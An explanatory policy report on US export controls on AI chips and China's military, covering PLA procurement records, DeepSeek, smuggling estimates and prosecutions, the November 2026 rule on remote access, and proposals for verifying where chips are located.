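Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, thinks supporters of the controls confuse the price of AI with the ability to build it. In *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war*, Kumar (2025) argues that advanced chips only make AI cheaper. He says China can use more chips of lower quality, connect them well, write better software and build the power stations to run them. He expects it would accept the extra cost, especially for military projects. He adds that network security, facial recognition, logistics and robotics can often use simple models that run on Chinese chips.

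DeepSeek's figures give this argument some support. If using Chinese chips tripled the $5.6 million bill for the final training run, any large military could still afford it. But Kumar assumes China can always buy more chips, and when factories can't make enough, even a buyer with unlimited money runs short. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. Kumar also saw signs that the benefits of the largest models were levelling off, but those models kept improving quickly through 2026, which makes it riskier for an army to rely on small ones.

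The sceptics' best argument is that an army at peace has little suitable training data, a point Allen himself stressed in his 2023 testimony. A model's training examples must closely resemble the conditions it will face. Satellites are an exception because they photograph foreign bases and ships every day, which is why satellite image analysis was among the most mature American uses of military AI. But those pictures won't train a missile's guidance system, because the missile uses a different sensor and approaches its target from a different angle. China's enormous collection of surveillance video won't help much either. Allen named data, money and personnel as the main limits on China's AI in the same document in which he defended the chip controls.

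More computing power can make up for some of the missing data. Engineers can generate artificial radar images or have software fight simulated battles, and the National Bureau of Asian Research found that the PLA is considering this. But if the designers of a simulation guess wrong about how an American destroyer jams a radar, more chips will only produce more data containing the same mistake.

There is little shortage of data for other tasks. Public text is plentiful in most of the languages that interest an intelligence service, and hackers can buy copies of the software they want to attack. A better general model should help with translation, document analysis and cyber operations almost immediately. So the argument that the chips matter to an army is strongest for intelligence and hacking, and weaker for weapons that must recognise an enemy under fire.

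An army also has to fit AI into the way it fights. The sceptics could cite Allen's example of stealth aircraft. A Soviet physicist, Petr Ufimtsev, published important early work on stealth in 1962, and no English translation was available until 1971. Yet the United States fielded a stealth aircraft in 1981, and the Soviet Union never did. Allen uses the example to warn that leading in AI research won't guarantee America a lead in military use. By the same reasoning, China could make better use of weaker chips. It could also get the best chips and waste them, if its officers don't trust the software or its units can't share data.

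CSET reviewed 59 articles by Chinese defence experts and did not find a shortage of computing power among the main obstacles they described. This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it looks, because the articles date from 2020 to 2022 and the first general chip rule came only in October 2022. Few people would have complained about a shortage of chips they could still buy.

Each side is probably right about different parts of the military. A chip shortage limits the training and heavy use of large models, but it is unlikely to be the main problem in a missile battery with unreliable sensors and inexperienced officers. Bresnick similarly expects tighter controls to hurt the PLA but calls it unreasonable to think they would endanger all of its AI plans.

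How soon the controls would have an effect also depends on what the chips are used for. Jennifer Kavanagh, an analyst at a think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, said the December 2024 controls wouldn't stop technology already on track for 2027, the year by which US intelligence believes Xi wants the PLA ready for an operation against Taiwan. The likely target was capabilities for 2035, she said in Defense Priorities' *China AI military use spurs latest U.S. chip export controls, analysts say* (2024). That timescale seems reasonable for new missiles and aircraft. Software is quicker to adopt, and PLA units were asking for tools built on DeepSeek's models within months of their release. Bresnick wants the United States to treat the controls as a way to delay China, and to use that time to protect its forces against the sensing and surveillance that China is trying to build.

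## Does China's military use American chips?

PLA researchers use some American AI chips, and PLA units have publicly asked for many more. Nobody has published a reliable count of the American chips the PLA has. The PLA also uses AI models that Chinese companies trained on American chips, and it probably gains more from those models than from the American chips it owns. Nvidia says the PLA has plenty of Chinese chips and would be foolish to depend on American ones, which could also be true.

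Most of the evidence comes from procurement records. A tender shows that a unit wanted a chip, and an award shows that a supplier promised to provide it. Outsiders need a delivery record or a later sign of use, such as a patent that mentions the chip, to know that it arrived.

### What the PLA asked for

The largest study so far, announced in WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), covers more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, found more than 540 records that listed a specific AI chip model. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

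These figures can't be read as a count of violations. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China without a licence until August 2022, and WireScreen dates the A800's 70 records to the year or so when that chip was legal. One purchase can also leave several records, for instance when a tender fails and the unit tries again. The H100's 58 records are the strongest evidence of violations, because that chip already needed a licence for China when it went on sale.

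The A800 appears in seventy records over about a year, roughly twice the A100's yearly average since 2020. PLA buyers therefore seem to have switched quickly to the A800, the slower chip that Nvidia made for China.

Nearly every branch of the armed forces sought this technology, including units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The biggest buyer was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance. In January 2024, one of its units in Beijing sought four servers with A100s that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Websites normally store passwords in scrambled form. Hashcat scrambles huge numbers of guesses and checks whether any matches a stolen entry. AI chips are well suited to this work because each guess is independent, and a few servers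 can do a lot of damage.

Another cyber unit bought A100s and A800s in 2023, along with security equipment from Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Juniper. WireScreen thinks the unit was building a range for practising attacks. That is plausible, since many Western networks use these brands, but the unit could also have wanted the equipment for its own protection.

McFaul and Bresnick, using a separate collection at CSET, describe hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. Besides the laboratory's May 2025 request for 16 H100s, they found a July 2025 request for a server with Nvidia H20s to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". They think such a server could help model weapons, among many other things. The H20 needed an export licence at the time.

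Some buyers are now seeking the H200. In August 2025 the PLA's Air Force Medical University issued a tender for eight, to train language models for medicine and disease monitoring, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*. At least seven universities that support the armed forces or the defence industry have sought H200s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military*. They often wanted a single server with eight chips, and some wanted to rent. Bloomberg found no evidence that any of them had broken US export rules, and couldn't establish whether they got the chips.

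A Chinese military unit that wanted competing bids for restricted American chips had little reason not to advertise. The US export rules apply to the seller, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* points out that buying and using the chips wasn't illegal in China.

### What suppliers agreed to deliver

The largest contract in the study, and the largest WireScreen knows of, is for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked computers. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded it to the Chinese distributor Digital China for 396 million yuan, about $55 million. At late-2025 prices, that sum is near the low end of the cost of a cluster like DeepSeek's, which has 2,048 chips. But the university also builds conventional supercomputers, so it may have spent much of the money on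 ordinary processors.

The study's author, John Costello, a former White House cyber official, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim goes too far because, as the newspaper noted, the records document suppliers' agreements to deliver rather than actual deliveries. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* is just as cautious about whether restricted items reached the military.

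Still, an award is much better evidence than a tender, because a company that signs a contract presumably expects to obtain the goods. The case of Sitonholy, a computer supplier in Tianjin, suggests that some did. In 2022 the company, then an "elite" partner of Nvidia, won a contract worth 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) to supply data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit in Guangdong. The Wire China found no record that Sitonholy fulfilled the contract. In 2024, however, the US Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American items to support the PLA's modernization, which it is unlikely to have done over unfilled orders. Nvidia says it hasn't done business with Sitonholy for several years.

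Other suppliers did fail to deliver. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, one of the Cyberspace Force's main research institutes, couldn't complete some purchases of American AI equipment after the controls of 2022 and 2023, and had to advertise them again in a different form. Costello told The New York Times that the military took about a year to adapt. It lowered some of its technical requirements and bought through new companies that made its role harder to see.

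WireScreen counted 374 firms in this trade. Some are large, publicly listed companies. Others have one employee and exist only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer, and some switched from trading food to distributing AI chips in a day. WireScreen concludes that the controls raised the cost of buying at every stage without cutting the military off. The claim about cost is better supported, since the records show failed tenders and extra middlemen. Whether the military kept its access depends on how many of the awards led to deliveries. Cheung's *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds*, which draws on other procurement records, likewise found that the controls imposed "meaningful constraints" until January 2026.

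Military buyers can also rent AI chips. The Joint Logistics Support Force, which supplies the rest of the PLA, awarded a contract worth up to 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for time on AI chips in data centres run by the Chinese company Paratera. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to price its own training, this would pay for about 1.4 million chip-hours, half of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. McFaul and Bresnick found a similar request from July 2024 for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer. The supplier had to be able to provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Renting makes enforcement harder because customs officers can't intercept chips that stay in place.

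Nvidia's sales network overlaps with the military's suppliers. Since 2022, at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids from blacklisted institutions, defence contractors' subsidiaries or buyers whose names the records conceal, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Many of these deals may have involved no Nvidia products, or only cheaper ones that Washington has never restricted. One partner, Shandong Yiran, said that its military contracts included nothing from Nvidia. Nvidia answered that any company could join its partner network, and that joining didn't mean receiving products. That is a fair point about any one contract, but such open membership suggests that Nvidia's vetting is weak.

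### Universities and institutes

C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, published the most precise count in July 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. It counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips cost about $1.7 million in total, or roughly $30,000 each. Buyers often included them in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handled many of the deals.

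Few of the examples look military. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, awarded a contract for four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but hadn't yet awarded the contract. Its link to the armed forces is its work for a ship design institute that belongs to a state-owned defence manufacturer. Peking University's health science centre ordered Nvidia networking equipment for medical AI. These examples are good evidence that restricted hardware was still on sale in China, but much weaker evidence that the PLA was using it.

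In a longer report that September, C4ADS (2026) said its findings almost certainly understated the number of diverted chips, because it examined only about six months of government records and counted only the chips explicitly mentioned in them. That is very likely right for China as a whole, but nobody can work out the army's share from it.

Universities with strong defence ties are a harder case, because their chips might be used for military or civilian work. Seven of them, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defense", have a long history of military research, and the United States has put them all on the Entity List. But according to 2019 figures in The Wire China, only 13 to 26 per cent of employed graduates from six of the seven worked for defence contractors.

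### Chips in use

The best evidence of actual use comes from Chinese researchers' patent applications. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering, which belongs to the branch that operates China's land-based missiles, applied for a patent on a system that finds targets in satellite or aerial images. The university said it had trained the system's model on A100s, according to a Reuters investigation reprinted by TechCentral. Reuters also found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which researchers at the National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons referred to using A100s.

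Reuters couldn't determine whether the institutions had bought these chips before the restrictions, and an A100 from 2021 would still have been good enough to train an image-recognition model in 2025. So the patents show that PLA researchers use American chips for military work, but not that the controls failed.

There is some evidence of newer purchases. 3DTested's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*, citing another Reuters investigation, reports that four Chinese universities, two of which do research for the PLA, completed purchases of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026, years after the chips came under export controls. One of the four was the Harbin Institute of Technology, a member of the Seven Sons that works on missiles, satellites and robots.

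### Models trained on American chips

The PLA can also benefit from American chips without having any, by downloading models that Chinese companies trained on them, such as DeepSeek's V3. Training V3 on a single eight-chip server would have taken about 40 years, so for language models, downloading is much more valuable to the PLA than the small servers in most of its tenders.

DeepSeek's use of Western hardware is typical. Developers used such hardware to train more than 90 per cent of the 130 language models released in China between 2017 and 2024, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that The Wire China cites. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA has asked for models from Alibaba and iFlytek as well as DeepSeek. They add that Chinese laboratories have reportedly also trained their models on the outputs of American models, so some of the American help came through software.

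US officials have accused DeepSeek of deliberately helping the military. In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that the company had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went beyond letting them download its models. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carried the interview. A State Department spokesman repeated the main charge on the record that October.

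The official said that DeepSeek was mentioned more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters couldn't verify the number, but it's plausible, since the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of such documents within six months. The mentions don't show that DeepSeek took part, because a company that publishes a model can't control who uses it. In the Jamestown Foundation's examples, other companies won the contracts and built tools on DeepSeek's models. Officials haven't published evidence that DeepSeek helped the military directly, and DeepSeek hasn't publicly responded to that claim. However, Chinese law requires companies to hand over data when the government asks, so it would have been difficult for DeepSeek to refuse to cooperate.

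Accounts also differ on which chips DeepSeek has. The same official said it had access to "large volumes" of restricted H100s. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it had H100s, but far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China said in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* that the company "reportedly" had more than 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may" have got round the controls. These accounts can all be partly true, because a company can train one model on legal chips while also owning illegal ones.

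In January 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, described internal Nvidia documents from 2024 in a letter to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek make its training much more efficient, according to *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026). *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek as a product that businesses could run on its hardware.

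Moolenaar didn't accuse Nvidia of knowingly helping the PLA. He wrote that there had been no public sign of military use at the time and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as a legitimate customer that deserved ordinary technical support. This concession strengthens his argument, because if Nvidia couldn't foresee where the model would go even with its engineers working alongside the customer, a promise of civilian use on a licence application can offer little assurance. He therefore wanted Lutnick to strictly enforce the ban on military use of the H200, even if this prevented all sales of the chip to China (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

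Such a ban seems unenforceable once a company publishes its model. The Commerce Department could forbid H200 buyers to release models for public download, but that would also keep those models from civilian users worldwide. Nvidia replied to the letter that China had more than enough chips of its own for its military. That doesn't address the point about DeepSeek, whose model was developed using Nvidia's chips, regardless of which chips the PLA later ran it on.

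This route may become less important as Chinese chips improve. McFaul and Bresnick write that the Chinese AI company Zhipu reportedly trains models on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run more of their finished models on domestic hardware. But according to *US report* (Stan, 2026), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission told Congress that chips from Huawei and its rival Cambricon still lagged behind Nvidia's and AMD's in November 2026. It found a "substantial" gap in computing power, largely because of the export controls.

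### Would the PLA rely on Nvidia?

Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, says that China has enough domestic chips for every military use "with millions to spare". This argument is better than Nvidia's critics tend to admit. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expected Huawei alone to produce millions of AI chips in 2026, The New York Times reports. An army that needed 10,000 of them would take at most one per cent of that output, and Beijing could order Huawei to serve the army first.

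Nvidia also argues that the PLA has good reason not to trust American products. Jensen Huang said the PLA "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk, and Rizzo compared the PLA using them to the American military using Chinese technology. Chinese regulators have also said that Nvidia's chips could be a security risk. Rizzo told Reuters that using restricted products for military purposes would be a "non-starter" without support, software or maintenance from the maker.

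Advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, Rizzo told The New York Times, and the PLA's requests are for far fewer. Nvidia says it is silly to think the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs."

Many PLA tenders require domestic technology. 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that is one of the PLA's largest suppliers of DeepSeek tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei's Kunpeng processors and Ascend AI chips and advertises its Chinese components. It appears to earn a significant share of its revenue from defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Landship, which fits AI into Norinco's military vehicles, also uses Huawei chips. Reuters found that organisations linked to the PLA seek and use Huawei's chips, but it couldn't confirm the Jamestown Foundation's view that the army was turning more to contractors that claim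 to use only Chinese hardware. Huawei declined to comment on military use.

A requirement to buy Chinese equipment doesn't always exclude Nvidia chips. WireScreen found that military buyers often asked for them inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur, so that the purchase looked domestic on paper. It's impossible to tell from brand names alone how many Chinese servers contain American chips. Where researchers name their chips, Nvidia has been ahead. Reuters found 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 from the same institutions that cited Huawei's Ascend. The comparison favours older choices of chip, because patents describe work that began some time earlier. Most of the institutions are also universities rather than military units.

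Researchers probably prefer Nvidia partly because of CUDA, the company's software for programming its chips. Years of AI code depend on it, and a laboratory that switches to Huawei has to adapt that code and find new bugs. Nvidia's chips are also faster. According to Bloomberg, Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said one eight-chip H200 server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for developing autonomous weapons or for cyber operations. He said the work would go much faster than on Chinese chips. Some military buyers may want the chips for other reasons, such as taking them apart to look for weaknesses or copy them.

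The PLA's own work needs far fewer than 100,000 chips, so the comparison with clusters of that size is a poor one. Those clusters train the very largest models, which the PLA mostly gets from companies. But "a few dozen" is too low an estimate. Even if every record that WireScreen found for the four restricted models were for only one chip, the total would be about 320, and many were for whole servers. Repeated tenders would lower that total somewhat, and some orders surely failed, but the university's 474-node cluster could by itself hold more than 320 chips.

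Much of the dispute between Nvidia and its critics is over what "rely" means. Nvidia is probably right that the PLA doesn't rely on American chips in the sense of being helpless without them. But PLA institutions do use them and keep asking for more, as the critics say, presumably because they expect better results than with Chinese chips. The case for export controls depends only on the critics' claim, which is compatible with Nvidia's.

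Huang used to say that China was not training its weapons on American chips. When lawmakers questioned him for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, he no longer offered that assurance and mostly answered that he didn't know or couldn't recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He could never guarantee this, since Nvidia admits that it can't track every resale, and the Rocket Force's engineers were using A100s to train a system for finding targets.

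No public source shows how many American chips the PLA has or what share of its computing they provide. The PLA keeps some purchases secret, possibly including the most important ones, and suppliers don't publish delivery receipts. McFaul and Bresnick, who have read more of these documents than almost anyone outside China, say they can't assess the scale. US intelligence agencies may have better figures, but most of what officials have made public is about DeepSeek.

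## How do restricted chips still reach China?

Chinese companies get access to restricted American chips in two main ways. Smugglers buy chips for a customer in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, then send them on to China without a licence. Officials call this diversion, and it breaks US law. Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres over the internet, which US rules generally allowed until 19 November 2026. The best estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, but the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that.

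### Which of these is illegal?

Chips can be diverted because they change hands several times before anyone uses them. Nvidia sells some directly to large customers, but many go to server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, then through distributors to small resellers around the world, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A smuggler needs a company outside China that looks like a real customer. Some use shell companies that buy modest numbers from resellers. Others set up working cloud businesses, buy in bulk and ship part of the stock to China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) recounts that sellers have told journalists they relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

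Until November 2026, an honest sale to a Malaysian or Singaporean company usually needed no licence. Shipping the chips on to China without a licence was a crime from the day that each type of chip first needed one. American export law "follows the goods", so foreign resellers are liable too, though prosecutors may have to get them extradited. Nvidia and the server builders are responsible for a reseller's conduct only if they had "knowledge" of it. A warning sign in an order obliges them to ask questions, so they can't avoid responsibility by ignoring it.

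A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy H100s could rent thousands of them in Malaysia, because renting didn't move the chips. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres still had to comply with sanctions and the bans on certain end uses.

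Chinese companies that owned chips abroad had less freedom than those that rented them, because their foreign subsidiaries have needed licences since November 2023. When BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, it also told data centres that had received chips without a licence that they could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026). The legal status of past renting isn't entirely settled either, as Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule makes "contestable" assertions about earlier data centres that served Chinese customers.

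### How many chips have smugglers moved?

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its researchers ran a simulation many times, each time drawing different values for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They based these values on press reports where they could. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI.

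The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS itself calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers can advertise the same server.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest estimate so far of the AI computing power smuggled into China. It measures this in H100-equivalents, with one Blackwell B200 counting as about two and a half. The median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025 is 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents.

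Epoch AI reached its figure from two directions:

- It added up the chips in known cases outside China, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the total for allegations that may be false and raised it for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of 530,000.
- It multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, and added a little for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave a median of 700,000.

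The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it appears. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the 282,000, and no court had ruled on either when Epoch AI published. The estimated share of smuggling that comes to light, with a median of 25 per cent, is a guess based partly on how often the authorities catch tax evaders. The calculation from sellers and a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents both borrow from CNAS's model, so these aren't three independent estimates.

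Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap, because smugglers would hide the servers from Malaysian customs and have little reason to hide them in China, where importing them is legal. At the prices in Epoch AI's two largest cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips.

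Smuggling on this scale is very likely real, and the lower end of Epoch AI's range is a much safer estimate than the median. None of these estimates includes rented chips or identifies the buyers. One of the larger known orders, for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances.

### The main prosecutions

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Another, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads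 guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

The scheme began around October 2023, when BIS tightened its rules. According to the indictment, the men sold servers to a company outside China that didn't have room to store or use them all, and brokers took most of them to China. The indictment says explicitly that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI reads other passages as meaning that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth of servers ended up there.

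The men also allegedly prepared for inspections by putting manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on replica servers that didn't work, to stand in for the real ones they had shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspectors were there.

Other cases are much smaller. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth $390 million, which the press linked to Nvidia chips. A plea deal in a US case against Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. Another US case concerned 400 A100s.

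Smuggling profits are large compared with what the US government spends on stopping smuggling. CNAS put the likely profits from three smuggling operations described in the press at $140 million, while BIS had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. The Trump administration has since asked Congress for $450 million for BIS as a whole in 2027, more than twice its 2025 budget.

### Megaspeed

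Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia and rented out the capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. This was generally legal, but US investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China illegally. Megaspeed and Nvidia both deny wrongdoing.

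Suspicion of Megaspeed rests largely on press reports that Epoch AI cites. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would be worth around $1.7 billion, and most seem to be Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy.

Some of the missing chips could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited, rather than in China. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having gone to China, but it assumes that at least half of the Super Micro servers were diverted. So far there is a documented discrepancy and an investigation, but no conviction.

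If a Chinese parent company controlled Megaspeed, Nvidia's chips would have needed a licence even if they never left Malaysia. Investigators have therefore looked at Megaspeed's warehouses and at its management's ties to China.

### Huang's testimony

Singapore had already charged the three men when Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He argued that the company's newest systems, at nearly two tons, were too heavy for anyone to carry off in a backpack.

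But on 3 December 2026 Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who add other companies' components and sell the machines to data centres or cloud providers. He also said that until recently he hadn't seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

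Huang said that Nvidia had acted on its suspicions of Megaspeed. Nvidia's general counsel put the company on a no-ship list after it wouldn't let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed servers during a site visit. Huang said he first learned in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips. Whether he misled anyone in May of that year depends on whether he knew by then. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said he had "repeatedly lied" to the public and to investors, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang had resigned on 12 November, after press reports about what AFP describes as his admitted affair with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

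His description of the supply chain is accurate, and the Super Micro indictment supports it, since the chips in that case were allegedly diverted after Nvidia had sold them. But Nvidia can check on buyers further down the chain when it wants to. The appliance maker's order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI counts those 2,400 chips as smuggled despite the visit.

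### The new rule on renting

The interim rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 is in force, but companies can comment on it until 19 January 2027. It requires a licence for new sales to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies or their subsidiaries. The requirement also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them out in this way. BIS will review applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that still applies to most chips for China itself.

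According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance at one data centre, or at several that work together as one. That is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. A Chinese company could still rent 750 H100s without triggering the rule if the data centre had no other Chinese customers. DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3 on 750 of its H800s, instead of the 57 days it took with 2,048. The rule is a real obstacle to training the largest models, but much less of one to training a model like V3 or running a finished model.

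Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". BIS gives military and intelligence reasons for the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It fears that rented chips could train models that help China develop weapons, spy on and disrupt computer networks, and spread disinformation.

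To limit diversion, the rule also requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company and the exporter reports the shipment. BIS can therefore question a company like Megaspeed before it receives any chips. Smugglers may move to other countries, but the Secretary of Commerce can extend the licence requirement to those too.

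Enforcement will be hard. Data centres have to find out who ultimately owns their customers, but a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary, as smugglers do when they buy chips. BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. But the same chips can train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is running.

The administration was divided over the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had blocked action on Megaspeed for months. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wall Street Journal that Commerce, which has to run the system, had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end".

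### Could a chip report where it is?

Modern AI chips already contain a secret key that proves their identity, and engineers can use it to show that a chip is outside China by timing its reply to a message. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore, called a landmark server, sends a random number to a chip, which signs the number with its key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the Chinese coast is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A round trip to China therefore takes at least 20 milliseconds, so a chip that replies in 5 milliseconds can't be there.

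A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the network may be congested or the owner may have rerouted the signal. Owners can also use private high-speed lines to make a distant chip look somewhat closer than it would over the ordinary internet. Anyone who takes control of a landmark server can fake the timings. Avellar and Grunewald suggest building many landmark servers near risky countries and registering each chip at a particular site.

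They still rate the method as highly effective, and it is cheap. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on the same idea, reportedly for Blackwell chips first. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which helps data centres keep track of their chips, is optional, so a smuggler wouldn't install it.

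The method also can't find a chip that isn't plugged in. Most diversion happens before installation, while servers are in warehouses or on ships, and the servers that Megaspeed reportedly wouldn't let Nvidia inspect were still in boxes. A chip that doesn't respond would eventually give the authorities a reason to investigate, but by then it might be in China.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining several checks, all of which they think the United States could introduce within about a year:

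- Inspectors visit the data centre. This works well but takes a lot of staff, and after the Super Micro case they should check that the servers actually run.
- Officials pick a chip by serial number and give its owner a day or two to deliver it to the nearest American embassy. An owner whose chips are in China would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would first need a register of who owns which chip.
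- Exporters use company records to look for hidden Chinese owners before they sell. This can stop a sale, but it can't show what happens to the chips afterwards.

They accept that a determined smuggler could get around any one of these measures, and aim to make smuggling more expensive. Because BIS is short of staff, they want private auditors to do much of the work, but the government does not yet have a system for accrediting them.

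### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some check of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. It is one of three export-control bills now attached to the House's annual defence bill, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

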